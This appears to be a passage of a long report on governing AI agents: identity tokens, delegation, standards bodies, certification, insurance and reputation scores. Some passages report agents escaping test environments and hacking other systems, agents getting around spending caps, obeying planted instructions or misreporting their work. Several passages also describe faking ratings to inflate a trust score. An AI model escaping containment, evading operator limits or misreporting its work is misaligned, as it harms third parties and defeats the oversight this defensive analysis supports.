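It is less clear what the name should refer to. The travel company may run thousands of copies of the assistant, each lasting a few minutes, and may replace the model next month. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. A fixed identity lets others build a record of the agent's conduct, but the record may describe a model the company no longer uses. An identity that lasts for one task avoids this problem, but it leaves others with no record of the agent's past conduct to check.

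The airline also needs to know for whom the assistant is acting. Under OAuth, the traveller logs in on the airline's own page and approves the assistant's request. The login service then issues the assistant a token, a short digital permit to show with each call. The assistant never sees her password. The contents of such a token might look like this:

```
{"sub": "traveller-4821",
 "act": {"sub": "travel-assistant-17"},
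 "aud": "https://api.airline.example",
 "authorization_details": [
   {"type": "flight_booking",
    "max_price": "450", "currency": "GBP"}],
 "iat": 1798794000, "exp": 1798794600}
```

The first line identifies the traveller and the second identifies the agent acting for her, so the airline can record both. The `aud` (audience) field means that only the airline should accept the token. The last line gives the token's issue and expiry times in seconds since 1970, here 9:00 and 9:10 a.m. on 1 January 2027.

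### What it may do

The token's price limit uses an extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests. Basic OAuth permissions are broader, and might let the assistant "book flights" without limiting the number or price. Many developers use something broader still, an API key that gives access to the whole service until someone cancels it. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, and that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

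A thief who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. A newer method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a cryptographic key that the agent keeps private. The agent signs each request with that key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

Security engineers try to give each program only the access it needs, a principle called least privilege. This is harder with agents because developers can't always predict what access an agent will need. An assistant that starts by booking flights may discover a rail strike and have to book a taxi too. If it already has broad access, it could do a lot of damage by taking an unexpected route to its goal. If it has to ask the traveller each time, she may get tired of the questions and click "allow" without reading them. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone so many login requests that they eventually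 approve one. It mentions one possible remedy, "flight plans", in which a person approves a series of actions in advance.

### Passing authority on and taking it back

Suppose the assistant delegates the hotel search to a second agent, which delegates the payment to a third. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one before it, and usually less. Engineers call this attenuation. The payment agent needs permission to pay £230 to one hotel, but not to see the traveller's flights. A draft standard called Transaction Tokens would carry information about the original permission along the chain. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists these repeated hand-overs among the main use cases for agent authorisation, along with agents that act for several people at once.

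Attenuation restricts each helper's authority separately, so it doesn't cap their combined spending. If the assistant may spend £250 on a hotel and gives two helpers a £250 limit each, neither helper has more authority than the assistant, but together they can spend £500. To prevent this, some service has to keep a running total or divide the budget between them.

Withdrawing permission is difficult for a similar reason. Suppose the traveller changes her mind at 9:03. If the airline checks only the signature and the expiry time, the assistant's token will work for another seven minutes. The airline could instead ask the login service on every call whether the token is still valid, but this takes longer and stops all bookings if that service is down. The delay can grow in a chain of agents. If each agent can issue a fresh ten-minute token just before its own expires, four hand-overs can stretch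 the original ten minutes to almost 50. The login service can prevent this by refusing to let any new token outlast the one it came from.

Standards for most of these steps exist or are in draft, but companies may not have adopted them. In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry group that maintains login standards, described a gap between the fine-grained control people expect of identity systems and what companies have implemented.

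The concept paper also leaves out a large part of the problem. It concentrates on agents inside a company and postpones the question of outside agents from untrusted sources, which the hotel faces when an unknown travel assistant contacts it. NIST acknowledged in an August post that consumer agents are harder to deal with, because a business has little control over their identities and may not be able to tell them from people. Even perfect identity checks would not have helped the customer who wanted San José in California, because her assistant would have had a valid name, a valid token and a price within the limit.

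### What NIST has issued since August

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting login tokens from theft and misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, continued the series that began with the August post and moved from bad habits to design principles. NIST is also adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI, and IDMWORKS, an identity consultancy, notes that two of the five planned versions cover single agents and teams of agents. These versions could matter more than the blog posts because US federal agencies have to follow the catalogue.

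In October, NIST, NSA and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which drew press attention in early December. It contains ten voluntary practices for handling agents that do things nobody told them to do. The term "Super Intelligence" follows an instruction from President Trump, which Morales (2026) reported on 30 September in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The document calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which seems to be its new name.

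The practices call for developers to prepare by limiting each agent's access, sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and building a way to shut it down quickly. Developers should also assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes. After an incident, they should keep the evidence, check their containment before restarting the agent, and inform the people affected, the government and the public. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) summarises the document for security professionals.

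Its definition of an incident is narrow. The agent must have taken significant actions, without instruction, that compromised the limits its operator had set. Actions that result from an attacker's planted instructions don't count, because someone instructed the agent to take them. If the travel assistant found a way around its spending cap on its own, that could be a "control incident". Being tricked by a dishonest server into sending away card details would count as an ordinary security breach under the same practices. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though it says companies that use such agents may also find it helpful.

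Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion piece of 3 December, that the document leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies advise developers to contact affected parties and to set up channels for third parties to report problems. But every practice is voluntary, so a company whose systems an agent has damaged can't require developers to do either.

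The European Union may take a harder line. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

### Work in other standards bodies

At least eight governments or other bodies, either international or outside the United States, are working on rules relevant to agents. They differ in who makes the decisions and how far along the work is.

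| Body | Who decides | Work relevant to agents | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF, which maintains core internet standards | Individual engineers, by rough consensus | Proof of identity for automated visitors to websites; publishers' preferences about AI use | Working groups active in October 2026 |
| W3C, which maintains web standards | Member organisations; anyone may join a community group | Agent protocols; tools that websites offer to agents in a browser | Community groups at work since 2025; their reports are not W3C standards |
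| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies | Terminology, risk management and management systems for AI | Main standards published in 2022 and 2023 |
| ITU-T, the standards arm of a UN agency | Governments, with company members | Requirements and evaluation methods for agents | Recommendation published in 2025 |
| ETSI, a European telecoms standards body | Members, mostly companies; national bodies vote on European standards | Basic security requirements for AI systems | European standard EN 304 223 announced in January 2026 |
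| CEN-CENELEC, Europe's general and electrical standards bodies | National standards bodies | Standards to support the EU's AI Act | First draft sent out for public comment in October 2025 |
| China's national standards bodies | Government and national committees | A series on connecting agents | Work began in 2025 |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Government agency | Governance framework for agentic AI | Published in January 2026 |

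These bodies duplicate each other's work less than the length of the list suggests, as Flanagan (2026) found when she compared two of them in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on cryptographic proof of identity for automated programs that visit websites. That would help with the case that NIST postponed, because the hotel could check which company's agent was visiting its site. The IETF's AI Preferences group instead deals with how publishers can state whether AI developers may train on their work. It does not try to enforce those preferences or check whether anyone respects them.

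The IETF is the closest of these bodies to the Agentic AI Foundation in style. It has no membership fee, publishes its standards for free and expects engineers to show working code. The contrast between industry protocols and recognised standards is partly artificial, because MCP's developers wrote the rules for calling a tool but borrowed most of the rules for verifying who is calling it. Many of the login standards that MCP uses, including OAuth, came from the IETF.

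SC 42's work is more general. Its standards on terminology (2022), risk management (2023) and management systems (ISO/IEC 42001, also 2023) all predate MCP, and a developer couldn't use them to connect an agent to an airline. They give regulators and companies a common vocabulary, which is useful when lawmakers have to define what a law covers.

China's series is much closer to MCP and A2A in subject. Its planned parts include the overall architecture, agents' identities, how agents describe and find one another, and how they call tools. If Chinese companies adopt it in place of the American protocols, an agent maker that sells in both markets will have to support both. The two sets of rules may still converge, since Huawei and Tencent have adopted A2A. China can also make a technical standard compulsory quickly. A mandatory national standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect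 on 1 September 2025, about six months after the government issued it.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make named people accountable, put technical controls in place, and tell users what they are responsible for. It contains no message formats, so a hotel chain could follow it whichever protocol its agent used. The framework is voluntary, but companies have some reason to take it seriously because the government that issued it also supervises many of them.

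### How a European standard gets legal force

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, they must allow effective human oversight and have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. A company that sells an agent for screening job applicants would want to know what "appropriate" means, and European law uses harmonised standards to specify this.

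The Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn the legal requirements into technical ones. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote. The Commission then checks whether each standard satisfies its request. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a high-risk system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

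The company may still choose another method, but then it has to show that the method satisfies the law. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, and an authority can rebut it with evidence that the product falls short. Following a standard on record-keeping would therefore not help the maker of the hiring agent if regulators found that nobody could effectively oversee the agent. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a full European standard, but the Commission did not request it under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption.

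The harmonised standards are late. The Commission requested them from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. The first draft to reach public comment, on quality management, did so only on 30 October 2025. That month the two organisations agreed to skip a final vote on some drafts if the earlier vote was favourable, aiming to finish key standards by the end of 2026.

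The delay in the standards also delayed the law. Rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but companies complained that they couldn't prepare without the standards. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as the hiring agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The travel assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so even a complete set of harmonised standards would have little effect on it.

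### Why trade law favours international standards

A government that writes its own technical rules can use them to keep out foreign products. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, is meant to prevent this. Under Article 2.4, if a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, governments must use it as a basis for their compulsory technical rules, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim, such as national security or the protection of health. Article 2.5 gives governments a further incentive to follow international standards. If a rule does so and has a legitimate aim, the WTO presumes that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily.

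Peru used this duty to win a case against the EU in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species, and Peru argued that an international food standard allowed the name for other species as long as the label identified them. By the same reasoning, if ISO had a standard for agents' identities and a country required its own national one instead, exporters' governments could challenge the requirement. They would have to show that the ISO standard could achieve the country's purpose.

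Under WTO rules, a standard counts as international only if the body behind it is open to all WTO members. In a 2012 ruling on a dispute between Mexico and the United States over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body found that a standard was not international because new countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. MCP is used worldwide, but the foundation behind it is made up of paying companies and is not obviously open to all WTO members. The openness rule gives ISO and ITU-T standards an advantage that a protocol cannot gain through downloads, which helps explain why governments compete to get their preferred technology into those standards.

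The advantage may be smaller for agents than for goods such as sardines, because the agreement covers only goods. Most agents reach their customers as online services, for which the WTO's rules on standards are looser. Enforcement is also weak. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses a case can often stall the ruling by appealing.

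### Slowness, rivalry and company influence

Supporters of industry protocols reply first that formal bodies are too slow. ISO allows up to 36 months to develop a standard. MCP now plans a release every six months, so it could go through six versions in that time. The European delays suggest that the problem is real. NIST's identity project also moved slowly, getting only from a concept paper to blog posts and related guidance between February and October.

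One way to keep public standards from going out of date is to leave message formats out of them. A rule that an agent must never spend more than its user has approved, for example, would have made as much sense before MCP's July revision as after it. Another way, which NIST is taking, is to learn from trials before writing guidance. GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* describes pilots and evaluations that feed into later guidelines, along with a project on barriers to using agents in healthcare, finance and education.

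Formal bodies can also adopt standards that industry has already built. In 2021 a Linux Foundation format for listing a program's components became an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962, through a fast-track procedure. MCP or A2A could follow the same route, but the ISO version might then fall behind the release that developers use. That is a reason to standardise only the stable parts, such as how a token records the user and the agent, and leave the rest to the maintainers.

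National rivalry is a harder objection to answer, partly because governments are open about it. NIST's page for the initiative includes the aim of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Foreign officials who read that have little reason to see NIST as a neutral host. China has promoted a larger role for the ITU, ISO and IEC, where governments or national bodies have more say than they do in a foundation of mostly American companies.

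An earlier dispute over wireless security shows both the danger and a possible remedy. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI, which foreign manufacturers could access only by working with Chinese companies. The United States objected, and China shelved the requirement in 2004. Two years later, ISO's members rejected WAPI and chose the security standard used in Wi-Fi. The international process produced a decision that manufacturers could use worldwide, although the rivalry continued and Chinese officials complained that the vote was unfair.

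The last objection is that large companies dominate public committees too. Standards work takes years and pays nothing, so most of the people who do it work for an employer with an interest in the result. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the members it identified on the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. Industry groups also supply much of the technical material, such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). A consumer organisation with one standards specialist can't follow all the bodies in the table above, let alone the new groups that Flanagan says seem to appear almost weekly.

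Public standards may not represent everyone, but they still differ from industry protocols such as MCP. EU law requires the European standards bodies to help consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses take part, and the EU pays for some of that work. These groups can object to a draft in committee, although only the national standards bodies can vote. If a standard is too weak, the Commission can refuse to publish a reference to it, and companies that follow the standard would then not be presumed to comply with the law. No public authority has a comparable power over the next version of MCP.

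The industry protocols are more open in one respect, since anyone can read the MCP specification online for free, while ISO and the European bodies sell most of their standards. In March 2024, in a case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to release harmonised standards on request, because they form part of EU law. The standards bodies depend on sales for part of their income, so governments would have to pay more of their costs if access were wider.

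## The case for certificates, trust scores and insurance

Even if every standard were free to read, a hotel chain would still have to decide which agents to deal with. Suppose 100 travel assistants book rooms at 200 hotel chains. If each chain tested every assistant itself, that would take 20,000 tests. A tester that all the chains trusted could test each assistant once and publish the results, which would take only 100 tests. Some investors, insurers and security specialists want private companies to do this work. Makers whose agents passed would win more customers and pay less for insurance, which would give makers a reason to be careful.

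The assistant's maker usually pays the tester and wants a good result. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by some estimates, more than 500 firms in the UK alone offer checks on AI systems, and that few if any are approved by UKAS, the national accreditor. The paper attributes this to incentives, because a firm that passes a bad agent may lose some of its reputation, but somebody else pays for the damage. An insurer has to pay claims itself, so it has a better reason to find the fault first. The paper discloses that three of its contributors, including the lead author, work for a company that sells this kind of insurance.

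### Why an insurer has a reason to test

Suppose an insurer covers a travel assistant that makes a million bookings a year. One booking in 10,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim is £400. The insurer can expect to pay 100 claims a year, or £40,000. If a £5,000 test finds a fault that causes half of the claims, and the maker fixes it, the insurer saves £20,000 a year. It can share the saving with the maker through a lower premium.

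Insurers normally estimate such numbers from past claims, but agents change too quickly for old claims to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to use realistic tests to estimate how often an agent fails, and deliberate attacks to estimate how badly it can fail. Insurers would then adjust the premium to reflect the agent's safeguards. Nuclear insurers have already varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for very good security.

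Advocates' favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers founded in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. It wrote standards and tested products against them, and buyers came to look for its mark. In 1996 it published a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code required the device three years later. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although other improvements in wiring and appliances may explain part of the fall. The comparison is also limited because an agent may change after testing, while an electrical device stays much the same.

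The record of cyber insurance is more mixed. In a survey of German businesses, losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have improved security, or careful companies may have been more likely to buy insurance. Many researchers doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm overall, partly because criminals have more reason to attack companies whose insurers will pay.

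An insurer also needs to charge careful and careless customers different prices. Suppose a careful company can expect £20,000 of claims a year and a careless one £80,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it might charge each £50,000. The careful company is then paying £30,000 too much and may drop its cover, which would leave the insurer with only the careless company, paying £30,000 too little. Economists call this adverse selection. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates that if each product had a single price, customers with low-risk agents, such as those that process documents, would subsidise customers with financial agents by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode before leaving.

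Testing would reduce this problem, but insurers may still do too little of it. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models insurance for companies that keep staff able to take over when AI fails. An audit that proves a company is careful helps the company win business. The insurer gets none of that benefit, and it loses the extra profit it made by charging the company an average price. The insurer therefore audits less than would be best for everyone. In the model, it would have more reason to audit if it could sell the certification.

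For now, most insurers' exposure to agents comes from ordinary policies that don't mention AI. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from those policies, and a few offer separate cover with limits of up to $50 million. Some of the new policies exclude widespread failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. An insurer has little financial reason to test for harm that its policies exclude.

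### AIUC-1

The most developed attempt to combine a certificate with insurance comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, compared the business to car safety in an interview for Goldman (2025), *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies."

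The company's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in six domains. This summary draws on two guides, *What is AIUC-1?* by Sigman (2026), who works for the audit firm Schellman, and *What is AIUC-1* by the consultancy CompliancePoint.

| Domain | What a company has to do |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Limit the agent to the data its task requires; keep one customer's data from reaching another |
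| Security | Test the agent with attacks; control access; defend against prompt injection |
| Safety | Have a third party test for harmful outputs; have people review outputs that the system flags |
| Reliability | Test for invented facts and unauthorised tool calls |
| Accountability | Name the people responsible; plan for failures; keep logs; tell users they are dealing with AI |
| Society | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm |

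Some of AIUC-1's requirements are quite specific. It requires safeguards against invented facts, such as filters that check an answer against its sources, and makes certification depend on test results. Other requirements are less specific. According to CompliancePoint, a company must "implement or document" its guardrails under the society domain, so a written account may be enough.

Certification begins with choosing which agent to assess. AIUC then looks for gaps between the company's practices and the standard, and helps the company close them. Next, AIUC attacks the agent to see whether it will invent facts, leak data, obey planted instructions or misuse its tools. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to audit against the standard, says this involves thousands of adversarial prompts. An outside auditor also reviews evidence such as code, settings and logs. Sigman says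 the process usually takes four to eight weeks.

The company must repeat the technical tests every three months and the full audit every year, and AIUC revises the standard quarterly. This schedule suits agents much better than a single test would, but a travel company that replaces its model the day after a test could still go almost three months without another test.

### One company, many roles

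Schellman (2026) became the first approved auditor in February 2026. Others have followed, including the British standards company BSI, which audits customers' policies and operating controls under its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. But AIUC approves these auditors itself. It also writes the standard, helps customers prepare, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

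The security specialist Zack Korman has argued that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares it to the credit-rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC earns more if more agents pass. It can make the standard easier if too many fail, and no outside accreditor can object. Customers choose their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient too.

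AIUC's founders reply that they would bear losses if certified agents failed. How much this protects buyers depends on how much of each loss AIUC would pay. Suppose AIUC would earn £60,000 in fees and commission from an agent that has a 5% chance of causing a £2 million loss in the coming year. If AIUC had to cover any loss in full, its expected loss would be £100,000. It would lose £40,000 on average by approving the agent, so it would do better to insist on repairs. If other insurers carried 80% of the risk, AIUC's expected loss would fall to £20,000, and it would gain £40,000 on average by approving the same agent.

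Other insurers are probably involved to some extent, since GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026) describes cover through Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers take on risks. These insurers have their own money at stake and could demand stricter tests. But the founders' argument doesn't apply when a company buys the certificate without the insurance, or when a loss falls outside the policy. In those cases the certifier still has a reputation to protect, as any auditor does.

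Combining the roles has one advantage, which follows from the model in *Insuring the Fallback*. A company that sells both the certificate and the insurance earns something from proving that a customer is careful, so it has more reason to audit than a company that sells only insurance. AIUC could keep much of that benefit while letting an independent body approve the auditors and a separate laboratory run the tests. Buyers already have some influence through the consortium around the standard, which AIUC says includes more than 250 security leaders. That figure comes from AIUC's description of itself in an announcement by KPMG, whose US firm holds a certificate.

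Even with independent auditors, the customer would still decide what to submit for certification, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". A travel company could submit the part of its assistant that searches for flights and leave out the part that pays for them. If both parts carried the same brand name, a hotel that saw the certificate might assume it covered payments.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

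The main alternative certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. It applies to any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI, whether it runs a shopping agent or an older system that recommends films. An accredited body first reviews the organisation's documents and the design of its management system, then checks whether that system works in practice, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains.

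| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The organisation's management of AI | A particular agent and the controls around it |
| Who approves the auditors | National accreditors such as UKAS | AIUC |
| Testing of the agent | The organisation must test, but the standard sets no pass mark | AIUC tests it against set pass marks |
| Timing | Certificate lasts three years, with annual checks | Annual audit, with tests every three months |
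| Revision of the standard | Probably every five years or so | Every three months |

Suppose the travel assistant invents a hotel's cancellation policy. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to decide how it will check its AI systems and to document those checks, but it has no rule about invented facts. The auditor might therefore ask whether the travel company defined a test, ran it and acted on the results. The company could choose an easy test and still meet the requirement.

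This makes an ISO certificate weak evidence about any one agent, but it can show things that AIUC's tests of the agent miss, such as whether its owner responds to complaints and has a plan for a serious failure. Sigman recommends getting both certificates. Schellman sells audits for AIUC-1 and Sigman works mainly on ISO certification, so both stand to gain from this advice, but it makes sense for a company whose agents handle money.

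### How trust scores work

A buyer comparing 40 assistants is unlikely to read 40 audit reports, so trust scores compress the evidence into a number or a badge. Four methods of doing this are common, and each can mislead in a different way.

The simplest method is user feedback, where a website collects ratings and shows the average or the share that are good. Users can judge whether the room an AI assistant booked was pleasant, but they may not notice that the assistant sent their passport details to a stranger.

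An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that work. If an agent obeys planted instructions in 30 out of 1,000 attempts, its rate is 3%. A tester who uses old, well-known attacks may get 1% for the same agent, while a more inventive tester may get 20%. The rates of two agents are comparable only if both faced attacks of similar difficulty.

A pass mark reduces such a rate to pass or fail. With a limit of 5%, an agent that fails 4.9% of the time gets the same badge as one that fails 0.1%. If each receives 100,000 hostile messages, the first will obey about 4,900 and the second about 100.

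Trout and colleagues suggest a composite score for agents that would combine their safeguards, monitoring, test results and management. It is modelled on a US system that scores towns' fire protection from 0 to 105.5, which property insurers use in setting premiums. The ranking of agents would depend heavily on the weights, and high marks on some parts could hide a low mark on another. Suppose reliability counts for 40% of a score, and security and management for 30% each. An agent with 95 for reliability, 40 for security and 95 for management gets 78.5. An agent with 78 for all three gets 78 and ranks lower, although most people would rather trust the second agent with their card details. Setting a minimum for each part would prevent this.

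### ERC-8004, a public registry of reputations

Most companies control their own agent registries, and some of these registries have no trust scores. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) notes that Amazon's registry handles search, permissions and logs but has no trust score. ERC-8004, a more open alternative, is a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public databases that many computers maintain together and whose entries nobody can delete.

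The first draft, by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), *ERC-8004*, proposed it as an extension of A2A. An Agent Card tells the travel assistant what a hotel's agent offers, but not whether strangers have had good experiences with it. ERC-8004 uses three registries to fill the gap:

- The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file describing it.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from people or other agents.
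- The validation registry stores the results of independent checks, as numbers from 0 to 100.

A validator might put down a deposit that it can lose for cheating, then repeat the agent's work. It might also check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer, or rely on secure hardware that reports which program it ran. These methods can catch an agent that misreports how it did a job. They are less useful for the customer who wanted San José in California, because a validator could confirm that the agent ran correctly even though it booked the one in Costa Rica.

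The reputation registry went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no live version of the validation registry by 13 May, so trust depended entirely on ratings. By then, people had registered more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains: Ethereum, BSC and Base. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of entries had a valid description file with an address for reaching the agent.

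Each rating contains a number and up to two labels for what the number measures. In the examples from SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, 87 under "starred" is a quality score out of 100, while 560 under "responseTime" is a time in milliseconds. Averaging the two gives a meaningless 323.5. Grouping ratings by label doesn't fully solve the problem, because Xiong and colleagues found reviewers using both a 5-point and a 100-point scale under the same label, "review".

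The designers left other companies to turn the ratings into scores. Quicknode, which runs a website for browsing the registries, counts only ratings between 0 and 100 whose labels look like scores. A website with different rules could show a different score for the same agent.

Scores can also imply more than the reviewer checked. In a record on the Quicknode (2026) site from 2 June, a reviewer gave an agent 95 for "successRate". In the explanation, the reviewer reported looking at the agent's registration and description and confirming that it responded, but did not mention any completed task. Eight days later, a reviewer using another address on Quicknode gave the same one-sentence explanation for scoring a different agent 81 for "accuracy". Both agents were supposed to detect people who operate many fake accounts.

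A developer raised a more basic objection in a forum thread called *ERC-8004*. An agent may give a different result each time, so a rating for yesterday's work doesn't guarantee today's. Many honest ratings could still show how often the agent succeeds, if the agent and its tasks stay roughly the same.

### Buying a better reputation

A simple average treats 9 good ratings out of 10 the same as 900 out of 1,000, although the second record is much stronger evidence. One common correction ranks agents by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates that fit the ratings reasonably well. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a formula for it in 1927:

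```
lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)
```

Here `p` is the share of good ratings, `n` is the number of ratings, and `z` is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 9 good ratings out of 10, the lower bound is about 0.60. With 900 out of 1,000, it is about 0.88, so the established agent ranks higher.

Now suppose the owner of the first agent creates 100 fake reviewers, and each gives it a good rating.

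| Agent | Good ratings | Share | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.60 |
| Established agent | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 0.88 |
| New agent with 100 sham ratings | 109 of 110 | 99% | 0.95 |

The new agent now ranks first, and 34 sham ratings would have been enough to put it there. Wilson's formula accounts for chance in small samples, but it assumes that the ratings are honest and independent. If they aren't, more ratings can make a false score look more certain.

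A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warns about Sybil attacks, the use of many fake identities. In that draft, reviewers needed the rated agent's permission, which kept out some spam but didn't stop an agent from approving its own fake customers. The version that went live dropped the permission step. It doesn't let an agent's registered owner rate the agent, but the owner can still do so from another account.

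Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of posting a rating at $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base, so the 100 sham ratings would cost $5.50 on Ethereum or $0.27 on Base. The registry's own average is even easier to manipulate because ratings can be almost any size. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

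To estimate how much of this was happening, the researchers traced where reviewers' accounts got their first funds and flagged groups that shared a source. These groups included about nine in ten reviewers on Base, nearly three-quarters on Ethereum and about 59% on BSC. Without the flagged ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid rating. A shared source isn't proof of fraud, since unrelated people can get their first coins from the same place. But the largest groups also gave many agents similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. The study didn't establish whether anyone lost money as a result, and the sums at risk were small. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in traceable payments.

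The study recommends using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence, and treating accounts with a common source of funds as one reviewer. A median would limit the effect of one absurd rating, but not of fake reviewers who outnumber the real ones. The study also recommends that each rating refer to a real payment or task. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings referred to neither. Requiring proof of payment would help less if owners could pay themselves, because they would lose only the transaction fees. Making reviewers risk a deposit would make cheating more expensive, but it might also discourage honest customers who have little to gain from leaving a review.

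### What a score has to state

The hotel chain can learn almost nothing about the travel assistant from a score of "97 out of 100". A more useful statement would be that an independent laboratory tested version 4.2 on 20 November 2026 with its flight, hotel and payment tools. The assistant booked the right trip in 291 out of 300 attempts, including 100 attempts with ambiguous city names. The success rate is still 97%, but the hotel chain can now judge whether the test resembles its own business.

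The result applies only to the version and tools that the laboratory tested. The list of tools also shows how much harm the agent could do, since an agent that can only search for flights can't empty a bank account. The task shows what the tester counted as success. Without a date, a buyer can't tell whether the result came before the latest change to the agent or the discovery of a new attack. Zeltser similarly advises buyers to ask which model versions, tools and data flows an AIUC-1 audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

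ERC-8004's rating files must include the time, but the tool and the task are optional. An owner can also change an agent's description or transfer its registry entry to someone else. Ratings are attached to the agent's registry number, so a new owner could run a different model under that number and keep the old reputation.

A buyer can't tell from a score, even an accurate one, how much to risk. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that ERC-8004 puts no limit on what a buyer can lose by relying on a reputation score. If the travel assistant will pay any amount to a hotel agent with a score above 90, a fraudster who buys that score for 27 cents could take thousands of pounds. A £250 spending cap would limit the traveller's loss to that amount, whatever the score.

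## The argument that untested controls endanger everyone, and the argument against it

Suppose 500 travel companies protect travellers with a £250 spending cap on their AI assistants, and all take the cap from the same code library. The library checks each payment separately and never adds them up, so an attacker who tricks one of the assistants could have it make ten payments of £249. Each company can truthfully tell its customers, insurers and auditors that its assistant has a spending cap, even though all 500 caps have the same flaw.

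Some researchers, security agencies and financial authorities worry about larger failures of this kind. Put together, their concerns form an argument with five premises:

1. Firms gain from showing that they have adopted controls.
2. The checks on those controls reward the right form more than working protection.
3. Many firms rely on the same protocols, code libraries, models and certificates.
4. A weakness in a shared part therefore hits many firms at once.
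5. Firms rely on agents more and more because they believe the controls work.

The conclusion is that a single weakness could do more harm than any of the firms had planned for, including to people who never chose to use an agent.

If the checks rewarded working protection, a tester would have tried several payments in a row and found the hole, and sharing the library would have been an advantage. If the companies had written their own caps, an attacker would have had to find a different hole in each. If the companies had not trusted the cap, they might have kept someone watching the payments, which would have kept losses small even with all 500 caps broken. Refuting any one premise therefore weakens the conclusion, though a milder version may survive.

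### Who makes the argument

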